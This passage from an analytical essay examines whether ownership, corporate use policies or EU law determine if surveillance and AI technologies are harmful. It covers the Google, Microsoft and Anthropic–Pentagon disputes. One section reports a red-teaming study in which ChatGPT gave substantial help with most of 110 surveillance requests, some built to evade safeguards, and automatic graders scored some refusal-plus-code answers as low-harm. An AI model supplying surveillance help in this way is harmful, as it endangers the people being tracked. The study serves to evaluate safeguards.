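If the spinners owned the mill, nobody would need to break a strike, and they could use the saved labour to shorten their working day. For those spinners, the fault would lie with the former owner.

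Changing the owner does much less for people outside the mill. Marx reports that the power loom threw 800,000 English weavers out of work, and that many families lived for years on two and a half pence a day. If a cooperative had owned the power looms and sold the same cheap cloth, the hand-loom weavers would still have lost their customers. Only a wider arrangement, such as a tax on the mills to support the weavers, would have helped. People who walk past a camera are in a similar position, because the system affects them whether or not they own a share of it.

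The mule also gave more power to any owner who did employ spinners, because it made strikers easier to replace. A generous mill owner might never have used this advantage, but his heir could. This is close to Winner's idea that some technologies suit a particular kind of authority. The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, sees the same struggle today. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes bosses using new technology as leverage to make workers less skilled and less secure.

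### Can an owner's interests travel with a product?

An owner's interests can end up in a model's weights. Schneier on Security argues that major models flatter their users and answer confidently without evidence because developers choose to train them to please. A school that downloaded such a model for free would get the flattery too, although it has nothing to sell. Researchers can test for the flattery by asking the model questions, so it is better evidence that interests are built into a technology than a general claim about capitalism. An owner's interests can therefore outlast a change of owner, although the school could train the model further to reduce the flattery.

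Jacobs concludes in *The Battle Does Not Stay On the Field* that the values in a surveillance product's design travel with it, and that buyers can't simply add responsible use afterwards. She reports on an April 2026 session with two Palestinian researchers, Ibrahim Rabai'ah and Ali Abdel-Wahab. Rabai'ah called the Palestinian territories a "living lab", where companies and armies develop surveillance on people who cannot meaningfully refuse it, including facial recognition at checkpoints, drones and biometric databases. The products are then sold abroad.

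Her account is persuasive about the people at the checkpoints, but she names no design feature that survived an export. A checkpoint system might, for example, have no way to delete a record because nobody there had a right to request deletion. A railway company that bought the system would get the same defect, however good its intentions. An auditor would need to compare the exported version with the original to find out whether real products have such defects.

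### Four systems and their owners

If ownership determined whether a system is good or bad, public ownership should remove the objection to surveillance. We can check this against two weather forecasters and two surveillance systems.

ECMWF is public and Google is private, but their forecasts do much the same thing for the people who use them. Ownership does affect access. ECMWF lets anyone download the weights of its six-week model, whereas Google could decide to keep its best forecasts for paying customers. That would be a good reason to keep funding a public forecaster, but hardly a reason to call Google's forecasts harmful.

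According to Acharya and colleagues, security forces in Xinjiang, in north-west China, reportedly use a state system called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform to monitor 13 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, by facial recognition. Because the state runs it, it doesn't need to make a profit for shareholders. Doctorow's example of a private system is Amazon's delivery vans, where cameras watch the drivers' eyes and mouths. Drivers lose points for looking in the wrong direction and aren't allowed to sing.

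| System | Owner | Can the people it affects refuse? | Can they hold the operator to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF forecasts | Public | Yes, by ignoring them | Indirectly, through their governments |
| Google forecasts | Private | Yes, by using another forecast | Weakly, through regulators or by switching |
| Xinjiang platform | Public | No | No |
| Cameras in Amazon vans | Private | Only by leaving the job | Weakly, through labour law or a union |

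The worst of the four, the Xinjiang platform, is publicly owned, so public ownership does not remove the objection. Someone who still believes ownership is what matters could reply that the Uyghurs don't really own the platform, because they have no say in how the Chinese state uses it. That is true, but this reply uses "ownership" to mean control by the people affected, which a private company could also give them. For example, a taxi cooperative and a taxi company might both let their drivers vote on whether to install cameras.

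In *Thwarted* (2026), Doctorow objects to billionaires because they are "unelected and unaccountable" and yet can ruin millions of lives. The same description applies to the officials who run the Xinjiang platform, so his objection fits unaccountable power better than it fits private property.

### The power to refuse

The two unobjectionable systems in the table are the ones people can easily refuse, but both are weather forecasters, so we can't tell from the table whether the problem is a lack of consent or surveillance itself. The power to refuse explains two other cases better than the kind of technology does. A patient on a heart monitor is under surveillance but can ask the nurse to take it off, and hardly anyone objects to heart monitors. No camera has watched a village that a government's forecast marks as a likely site of conflict over water, but the village can't refuse the label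 and may have a real grievance if soldiers arrive.

In *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, Ball (2026) complains that talk of "dual use" sounds "as if the choice is up to us". The choice is not up to the van driver or the Uyghur shopkeeper. Consent also comes in degrees. A driver who signs a contract that mentions cameras has agreed to them, but that consent is much weaker if the driver has rent due next week than if they have three other job offers.

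Consent is not always enough. Police don't need a murderer's permission to search for him, and a public health agency can't let people opt out of every disease count. Where letting people refuse would defeat a legitimate purpose, they need other protections, such as a judge who must approve the search, a record of who ordered it, and a way to dismiss an official who abuses the power. Ownership matters because it affects which of these protections are available. Voters can remove a mayor who runs a camera network but not the head of a company that runs one, and in a country without real elections they can't remove either.

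Accountability can also be lost when a system has many owners and operators. The Palestinian researchers whom Jacobs heard argued that responsibility for a mistake spreads across technical, legal and institutional layers until nobody can tell who is responsible. Suppose a camera network wrongly identifies a man and police detain him for a night. The software company says the photograph was poor, the police say the software reported a match, and the ministry says it followed the purchasing rules. These statements could all be true. If the state took over the software company, there would be one fewer party involved, but the man would still have no one to sue. A rule that the police must pay compensation for every wrongful detention would give him someone to sue, whoever owned the software.

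The power to refuse also depends partly on the technology. A marcher who doesn't want the police to identify her can cover her face, keep her distance from the cameras and change her coat on the way home. A model like Swin-BIDDS makes some of these methods less effective, whether a public or a private body runs it. The self-acting mule similarly weakened strikes in every mill where workers had an employer. Asking who runs a system therefore can't fully replace asking what it does, because some systems make it harder for people to resist whoever is in charge.

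### When more people can own a model

Alkhatib's view of AI as a project to centralise power fits the largest language models better than it fits forecasting. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can train Otter Weather in a few days, so a small country's weather service could run its own forecaster without worrying about what Google charges. But it wouldn't own the satellites or the archive, so it would still depend on ECMWF for the historical records in the training data, and probably for the daily description of the atmosphere from which each forecast starts.

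Schneier on Security gives two examples of wider ownership of language models. Swiss public institutions built Apertus on public computers, with data they had permission to use. Chinese companies give away smaller models that can run on personal computers. The essay argues that continually retraining models at the largest possible scale is a commercial choice, not something AI itself requires.

Wider ownership can reduce the danger of concentrated power, but it makes abuse harder to police. Suppose a surveillance model is so expensive that only 20 organisations can afford to train one, and 5% of them abuse it. That is one abuser, perhaps a government that tracks a million people. If the cost falls until 20,000 organisations can afford a model, and only 1% abuse it, there are 200 abusers. If each tracks 2,000 people, such as a company's staff or a landlord's tenants, the total is 400,000.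 Fewer people suffer, and none of these abusers has as much power as the government had, but a court or a newspaper now has to find 200 abusers instead of concentrating on one. The government can also use the cheaper model, so the total might be 1.4 million.

Cheap training spreads surveillance less quickly than forecasting because a landlord also needs cameras and photographs of the people he wants to identify. Every forecaster can use ECMWF's archive, but a gallery of tenants is useful only in one building. If somebody trains a model on a large collection of labelled photographs and publishes the weights, however, other people no longer need that collection or the training. The developer then cannot choose who owns a copy.

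## Can a company allow some uses and refuse others?

If only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, and not the technology itself, a company that makes one should be able to permit the good uses and refuse the bad ones. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all tried this with surveillance or weapons. How well such limits work depends first on how much control the company keeps over the technology.

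### Methods, weights and hosted services

Nobody controls how a published method is used. Microsoft researchers invented the Swin Transformer, but the company has no practical say over who builds a body-recognition model with it.

Developers who release a model's weights can attach a licence that forbids some uses. An ordinary open-source licence permits every use. A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, lets people download, change and share the model, but it lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who shares the model or an adapted version to forbid them too. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The forbidden uses include predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime.

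Programmers object that licences restricting use aren't open source. Most of them follow the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out any licence that discriminates against a field of activity. If every developer writes a separate list of banned uses, somebody who combines five models has to obey five lists, some of them vague. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, since a training procedure rather than a person sets them. If it doesn't, the licence binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may have no obligation to the developer.

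The biggest difficulty with Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) is enforcement. The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, and a secret police force won't report its own violations. RAILs therefore mostly restrain companies and universities whose lawyers read licences. They can still keep a model out of commercial products, but they are least effective against the users people fear most, such as secret police.

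A company that runs a service on its own computers, as Google does with WeatherNext 3, has much more control.

| What the company supplies | Can it turn a user away? | Can it see the use? | Can it stop the use later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method | No | No | No |
| Released weights with a licence | Only on paper | Only if somebody reports it | Only through a court |
| Storage and computing on its own servers | Yes | Only by opening the customer's files | Yes, but the customer can move the files |
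| A model on its own servers | Yes | Yes, if it keeps and checks the requests | Yes, but the customer can switch to another model |

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool, which was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could act because the users had typed their plans into its own service, but the ban could not stop them from finishing the tool with a model they had downloaded.

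### Google's pledge

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US defence programme that used object recognition to speed up the analysis of drone footage. Employees protested, and Google's part in the programme ended in 2019. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, traces the company's 2018 AI principles to those protests.

The principles had a section called "AI applications we will not pursue". It covered weapons and, as quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The surveillance rule excluded only surveillance that broke international norms, and Google decided for itself whether a project did. The principles were a statement about the company's own conduct rather than a contract, so no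 customer or court was ready to enforce them. In the Maven case, the most effective check had been Google's own staff.

Google deleted the section on 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this was only weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" but does not name any use it will refuse. Senator Markey's office criticized the new language as vague in a letter.

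Google replied that democracies should lead in developing AI, guided by values such as freedom and equality, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. It is reasonable to argue that if armies are going to use AI anyway, a democracy may be safer when its most capable companies work with its army than when they leave that work to others. This supports working with democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

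Google's withdrawal kept its own engineers out of Maven, but the military use continued with other suppliers. Palantir, an American data company, supplies a version called the Maven Smart System. According to investigations that Hussain cites, this version included a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports by the time of an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. It is unclear how much the language model contributed to the strike.

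### Microsoft and the phone calls

Microsoft, which makes the weather model Aurora, also rents out storage and computing through its cloud service, Azure. Its terms of service forbid customers from using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike Google's principles, this rule is part of a contract, so the company can cut off a customer who breaks it.

In May 2025, after press reports and staff complaints, Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. On 6 August, The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military unit was storing phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Amnesty International identifies the unit as Unit 8200,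 an intelligence unit, and describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilians' calls.

Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. He said that the investigators had studied Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, without opening any of the ministry's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. They could support parts of The Guardian's account, but they could not show what any recording contained.

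Smith said the investigation followed two principles, that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that it does not look at its customers' content in such investigations. Both protect privacy, but the second makes the first hard to enforce. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), an American peace and justice group, stresses that The Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, found the misuse. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

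Microsoft's last report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), confirms the earlier findings and promises closer review of national security contracts before signing, clearer guidance on employees' security clearances abroad and a channel for anonymous reports. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that nobody ever examined the military data. None of the new measures would change that, so the next discovery may also depend on a journalist.

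The cut-off shows that a company can be selective. Microsoft stopped some services and kept others, including work on protecting Israel from cyberattacks. But according to its report, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision ended only its own part in the surveillance.

Refusal also had a drawback, because intercepted calls can help prevent attacks or convict attackers. Someone who thinks mass collection was wrong can still want such recordings used in court. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the restrictions are complicating an American prosecution. The defendant, Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings.

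Microsoft did judge individual uses when it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the attacks, approving some requests and refusing others. This is close to what the argument about good and bad uses requires. Microsoft could do it because the help was limited and it supervised the work closely, whereas companies don't sell cloud storage on those terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

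Google set rules for itself and Microsoft enforced a rule against a customer, but one customer rejected Anthropic's rules for its AI model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

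In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

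Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger soldiers if a model refused to work during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Anthropic also says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News.

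Banning a use in a contract doesn't let a supplier see what analysts are doing with its model, especially on classified networks. OpenAI's agreement with the department, announced in February 2026, tries to solve this through both the contract and the design of the service. According to Hussain, it prohibits mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting, and it keeps the models in the cloud, where OpenAI does not have to hand over a copy. This gives a supplier more power to enforce its terms, but to a commander, a model that the supplier can withdraw is the risk that Hegseth described.

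Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed with each other about the labels. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one label as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

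The decision worried other companies, according to CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

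### What ChatGPT did with requests about surveillance

These disputes were about large customers with contracts. Most people who use a chatbot never negotiate terms, so the company has to rely on the model to decline bad requests. Hussain tested how well this works using 110 requests for help with surveillance in seven categories, including planning camera networks, writing monitoring software, profiling individuals and inferring private facts about people. Half were plain requests that an ordinary user might type, and the other half tried to get round the safeguards.

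Hussain put each request to the free public version of ChatGPT in a new session between March and May 2026, then read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 73 of all 110 (66%). It helped least with disinformation and censorship, in 8 of 18 cases, and most with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, in 11 of 12. In those combined requests, it seems to have handled each component as a routine technical task without accounting for the danger of joining them.

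These figures don't show how often ChatGPT helps people who ask about surveillance in real life. Hussain wanted to see what kinds of help it could produce, not to draw a fair sample, and revised the requests after trying early versions on ChatGPT. One person judged the answers, though two AI models that graded them separately agreed in 85% to 95% of cases. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of its model the public site uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

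A count of refusals also misses important information, because some answers included both a refusal and help. One opened with a refusal to help suppress dissidents, then outlined how a surveillance system would find the organisers of protests. A few others contained a refusal along with working code for a narrower version of the request. Two standard automatic graders gave the answers with code low scores for harm, so a company that relied on such graders would have thought its safeguards had worked.

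Counting every answer as a failure would be just as misleading. Suppose a railway station manager looking for lost children and an official looking for dissidents both ask how to match faces across many cameras. Their requests could be identical, and so would the answers. A simple count would record either two failures or none, depending on which person the tester had in mind.

Hussain proposes asking whether an answer gives an attacker much more ability than information available elsewhere would. A skilled surveillance engineer would gain little, because most of the information is in manuals and forums. A small police force with no engineers might gain a lot from a chatbot that gathers the information, adapts it and answers follow-up questions. Hussain did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

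A company that monitors its users for abuse may flag far more innocent requests than abusive ones. Suppose it receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them come from people planning abusive surveillance. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 abusive requests and 99,990 innocent ones. The company would have to review about 100,000 requests a day or block about 111 innocent requests for every abusive one. It could do better by checking who its customers are, but it would then be collecting more data on people in order to prevent surveillance.

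### Should governments or companies set the limits?

The argument for letting governments decide is that voters can remove them and courts can overrule them, whereas a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. Smith made part of this point when he wrote to Microsoft's staff that the company "is not a government or a country". An army also needs to know that its tools will work, and it would struggle if each supplier forbade different missions. Company limits are also not very stable, because a company is free to drop them, as Google did with its pledge less than seven years after adopting it.

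But the government in these disputes is also the user, so if a contract permits "any lawful use", the department's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, perhaps in secret. Lawful surveillance can still be wrong, and a general duty to supply any lawful use would require companies to help dictatorships whose laws allow nearly anything. Elections also don't protect people who can't vote in them, such as the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls an Israeli government unit recorded. Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans would not have protected them, but Microsoft's rule did, at least in principle, because it covers civilians in every country.

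Companies may also know better than their customers when a product is unreliable. This supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons more than its limit on surveillance, because surveillance can be objectionable even when the software works perfectly.

Distinguishing between declining a sale and punishing the seller settles some of the disagreement. A company can refuse to sell for a purpose it thinks wrong, and a government can buy from somebody else. The department could fairly say that barring its contractors from using Claude in work on its own systems is part of choosing what it buys. It is much harder to defend in that way forbidding those contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, which is one of the orders Lin blocked. The courts still disagree about whether Hegseth acted to protect soldiers or to punish a critic.

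The effect of a refusal also depends on the number of suppliers. If one of ten equally good suppliers refuses to help with surveillance, the government can use the other nine, and the refusal protects hardly anyone. If there is only one supplier, its terms can limit what an elected government does. A company's refusal is therefore most effective at preventing surveillance when the company's power over the government is hardest to justify. A law against a particular use avoids this problem because it binds every supplier and the government's own programmers.

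## Do laws restrict the technology or its uses?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which binds suppliers and most government bodies, mostly regulates what people do with AI systems. But its rules on the largest models apply to the technology itself, as do many export controls.

### Bans on particular uses

Article 5 of the Act prohibits a short list of practices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, gives the current wording.

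| Practice | What the Act bans | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Face databases | Building them by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Databases from other sources, such as driving licences |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety purposes, and other places, such as shops |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, and predictions about people that also use other evidence |
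| Live biometric identification in public | Use by police | Three exceptions, searches of recorded footage, and private operators |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act's prohibitions the first red lines for AI in any law. Most other red lines come from voluntary rules, such as companies' own use policies. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still forbid uses that the Act does not prohibit.

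For the first three practices, the Act also bans selling a system for the forbidden purpose. For live identification it bans only the use, so companies may still sell the equipment to the police. The police may use it only to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, including murder, sabotage and environmental crime. The country must first have passed a law allowing such use. A court or independent authority must then approve each search, although in an emergency the police can start the search and apply for approval within 24 hours.

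Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone. This rule is sensible for a model like Swin-BIDDS. If police used the model to look for a kidnapped woman in a crowd of 50,000, it would flag about 50 other people, even with false matches limited to one in 1,000.

### High-risk uses and the delay

The Act permits other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk. These uses include selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who receives benefits and assessing asylum claims. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must test them and assess their risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.

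The high-risk list also includes "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. The definition covers physical features in general, including body shape as well as faces. But it describes comparing people with a reference database, so a system that follows an unknown woman across ten cameras without naming her might fall outside it, unless earlier images of her count as a database.

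The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. It explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

A company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a body-recognition system in 2027 could therefore search recorded footage of a demonstration for almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. The ban on live identification already applies, as does data protection law.

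### The military exemption

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Lawmakers argued in *Recital 24* that the EU treaties justify this exclusion and that public international law governs defence. Garcia and Katirai object that the exclusion creates a "legislative void". For example, the Act bars employers from using software to read their workers' emotions, but it does not bar an army from using the same software on people it detains.

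The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, because a system that an army shares with the police has to follow the rules when the police use it. But Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. A government could assign surveillance of a protest movement to its intelligence service instead of its police, and argue that the Act no longer applies. The same surveillance would then fall under different law because its official purpose had changed.

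### Rules on large models

A chatbot can help a farmer or a secret policeman, so a list of uses gives little guidance on how to regulate the model behind it. The EU AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must document how they trained the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release their weights under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

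Models that pose "systemic risk" face stricter duties and do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

The larger version of Otter Weather is about 37,000 times below this threshold. It took about ten days, or 864,000 seconds, to train on an Nvidia A100 processor that can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, for a total of no more than 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS would be exempt anyway because each does only one job. The amount of computing is a rough guide to how many things a general model can do, but a small model that identifies people can be more dangerous to a protester than a large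 one that writes poetry.

### Export controls in Europe, the United States and China

The EU's export regulation, 2021/821, restricts both technologies and their uses. It lists controlled items by their technical features, and exporters need permission to sell them abroad even to a harmless buyer, though officials consider the buyer's intentions when deciding. It also covers some unlisted cybersurveillance equipment if the buyer is likely to use it for internal repression. Such equipment must be specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, so it is debatable whether a drone with a body-recognition model qualifies. The controls do not apply to published research and software, and a police force inside the EU can buy from a European company without an export licence.

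In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal restricted the technology itself, since it affected customers regardless of how they used the models. By contrast, Anthropic had tried to restrict the government's uses of its technology in its dispute with the Pentagon.

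China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some that involve models, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but would still let foreigners use them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. But a foreign police force could still use a Chinese model through a website for surveillance, so the draft mainly controls who can hold a copy of the technology.

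Because both the European and the Chinese rules exempt published work, neither would restrict the Swin Transformer.

### What applies to a weather model and a body-recognition model

The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably includes Swin-BIDDS as it stands. The table therefore assumes that companies build Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS into products for sale in the EU.

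| Rule | Otter Weather | Swin-BIDDS |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | None applies | Police may not use it live in public, apart from the three exceptions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Only in a safety role, such as deciding when to open a reservoir's gates | Yes, from December 2027, if the product identifies people at a distance |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No |
| EU export regulation | Probably no licence needed | Perhaps a licence, if the buyer might use it for repression |
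| US action of June 2026 | No | No |
| China's draft, for a Chinese equivalent | Exempt if already public | Exempt if already public |

The rules that treat the two models differently all depend on how people use the models. The American action and the rules on general-purpose models apply to neither. A licence for every product that uses the Swin Transformer would apply to both, and would burden weather forecasters for no benefit.

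Regulating the technology can still be precise if the rule applies to the trained model. Lawmakers could require a licence for any model that identifies people from more than 100 metres away. That would cover Swin-BIDDS but not Otter Weather, whoever buys them. It would also apply to a mountain rescue team, but a list of uses can burden good uses too. The existing high-risk duties cover remote identification whether the operator is looking for a lost walker or a dissident.

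### The ban on "nudification" apps

A newer rule combines the two approaches. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that from 2 December the AI Act prohibits AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

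Businesses and public bodies break the rule if they use any AI system to make such images on purpose. Developers break it if they sell a system intended for this. They also break it if they sell one whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Those steps could include removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output.

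The developer's duty matters because the Act's duties for users don't cover people acting for purely personal reasons. A man at home who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague may be breaking criminal law, but he isn't breaking the AI Act, so authorities can use the Act only against the company that supplied the app.

In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the EU had agreed the final text, the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or trick those systems into ignoring their restrictions. The final rule partly meets this concern, because it requires reasonable rather than perfect safeguards. But developers must still allow for foreseeable tricks that work "without requiring significant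 technical modification". Users can often remove an open model's safeguards with a little further training, so courts will probably have to decide how much modification is significant.

### Harm that is hidden or permanent

Lawmakers have a good reason to regulate the technology when they can't see the harmful uses. Suppose ten nudification apps have 10,000 users each. If police can trace one user in 100, they would stop 1,000 of the 100,000 users. If a regulator instead shut down eight of the apps, and half of their 80,000 users found another tool, 40,000 people would stop. Ten companies are also much easier to find than 100,000 users.

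Surveillance is often hidden too. A marcher can't tell whether a camera above the square is running a body-recognition model, and she can't complain about a search she doesn't know about. The Act tries to deal with this by requiring police to get approval before live searches, and by requiring annual reports on how often they make them. These measures work only if the police apply for approval, so they offer little protection against a force that ignores the law.

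The other good reason is that some harm is permanent. Before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome. A wrong weather forecast is obvious by the next day, and forecasters can correct the model. Nobody can reliably recall a fake nude picture that has spread online, or model weights that strangers have downloaded.

In a hypothetical case, a technology has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and restricting it would forfeit 20 units of benefit from its good uses. If courts could later undo 90% of the harm, the expected loss without a restriction would be 5% of the remaining 100 units, or 5 units, so it would be better to wait. If nobody could undo any of the harm, the expected loss would be 50 units, so it would be better to restrict the technology.

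By the same calculation, the objection about good uses succeeds if the restriction would sacrifice 60 units of benefit because hospitals and forecasters depend on the technology. Even permanent harm would not justify the restriction at these odds. A safeguard that sacrificed only 10 units and prevented most of the harm would be better than either a ban or no rule. The nudification rule takes roughly this approach. For released weights, though, any safeguard has to come before the release, when regulators know least about how people will use the model.

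### Does regulating a technology mean that it is bad?

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition leaves out benefits, so a technology can be risky and still do far more good than harm. Cars kill people every day, and most countries license drivers without treating cars as evil. Similarly, the Act presumes that very large models may be dangerous, but developers can present evidence that theirs are not.

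Export controls are even weaker evidence that a technology is bad. The EU's list includes lasers and avionics, which European companies make and sell at home. Governments often restrict exports of a technology because they value it and don't want a rival to have it. An American or Chinese official who thought advanced AI was simply harmful would want to stop it at home too.

The nudification rule comes closer to a moral judgment. No company may sell an app in the EU that is intended to undress people in photographs without their consent, however carefully the company runs its business. But the judgment applies to the system and its purpose, not the methods behind it. The Omnibus explicitly allows developers to keep improving AI's ability to generate and edit images, and the same image generator is legal if it has adequate safeguards.
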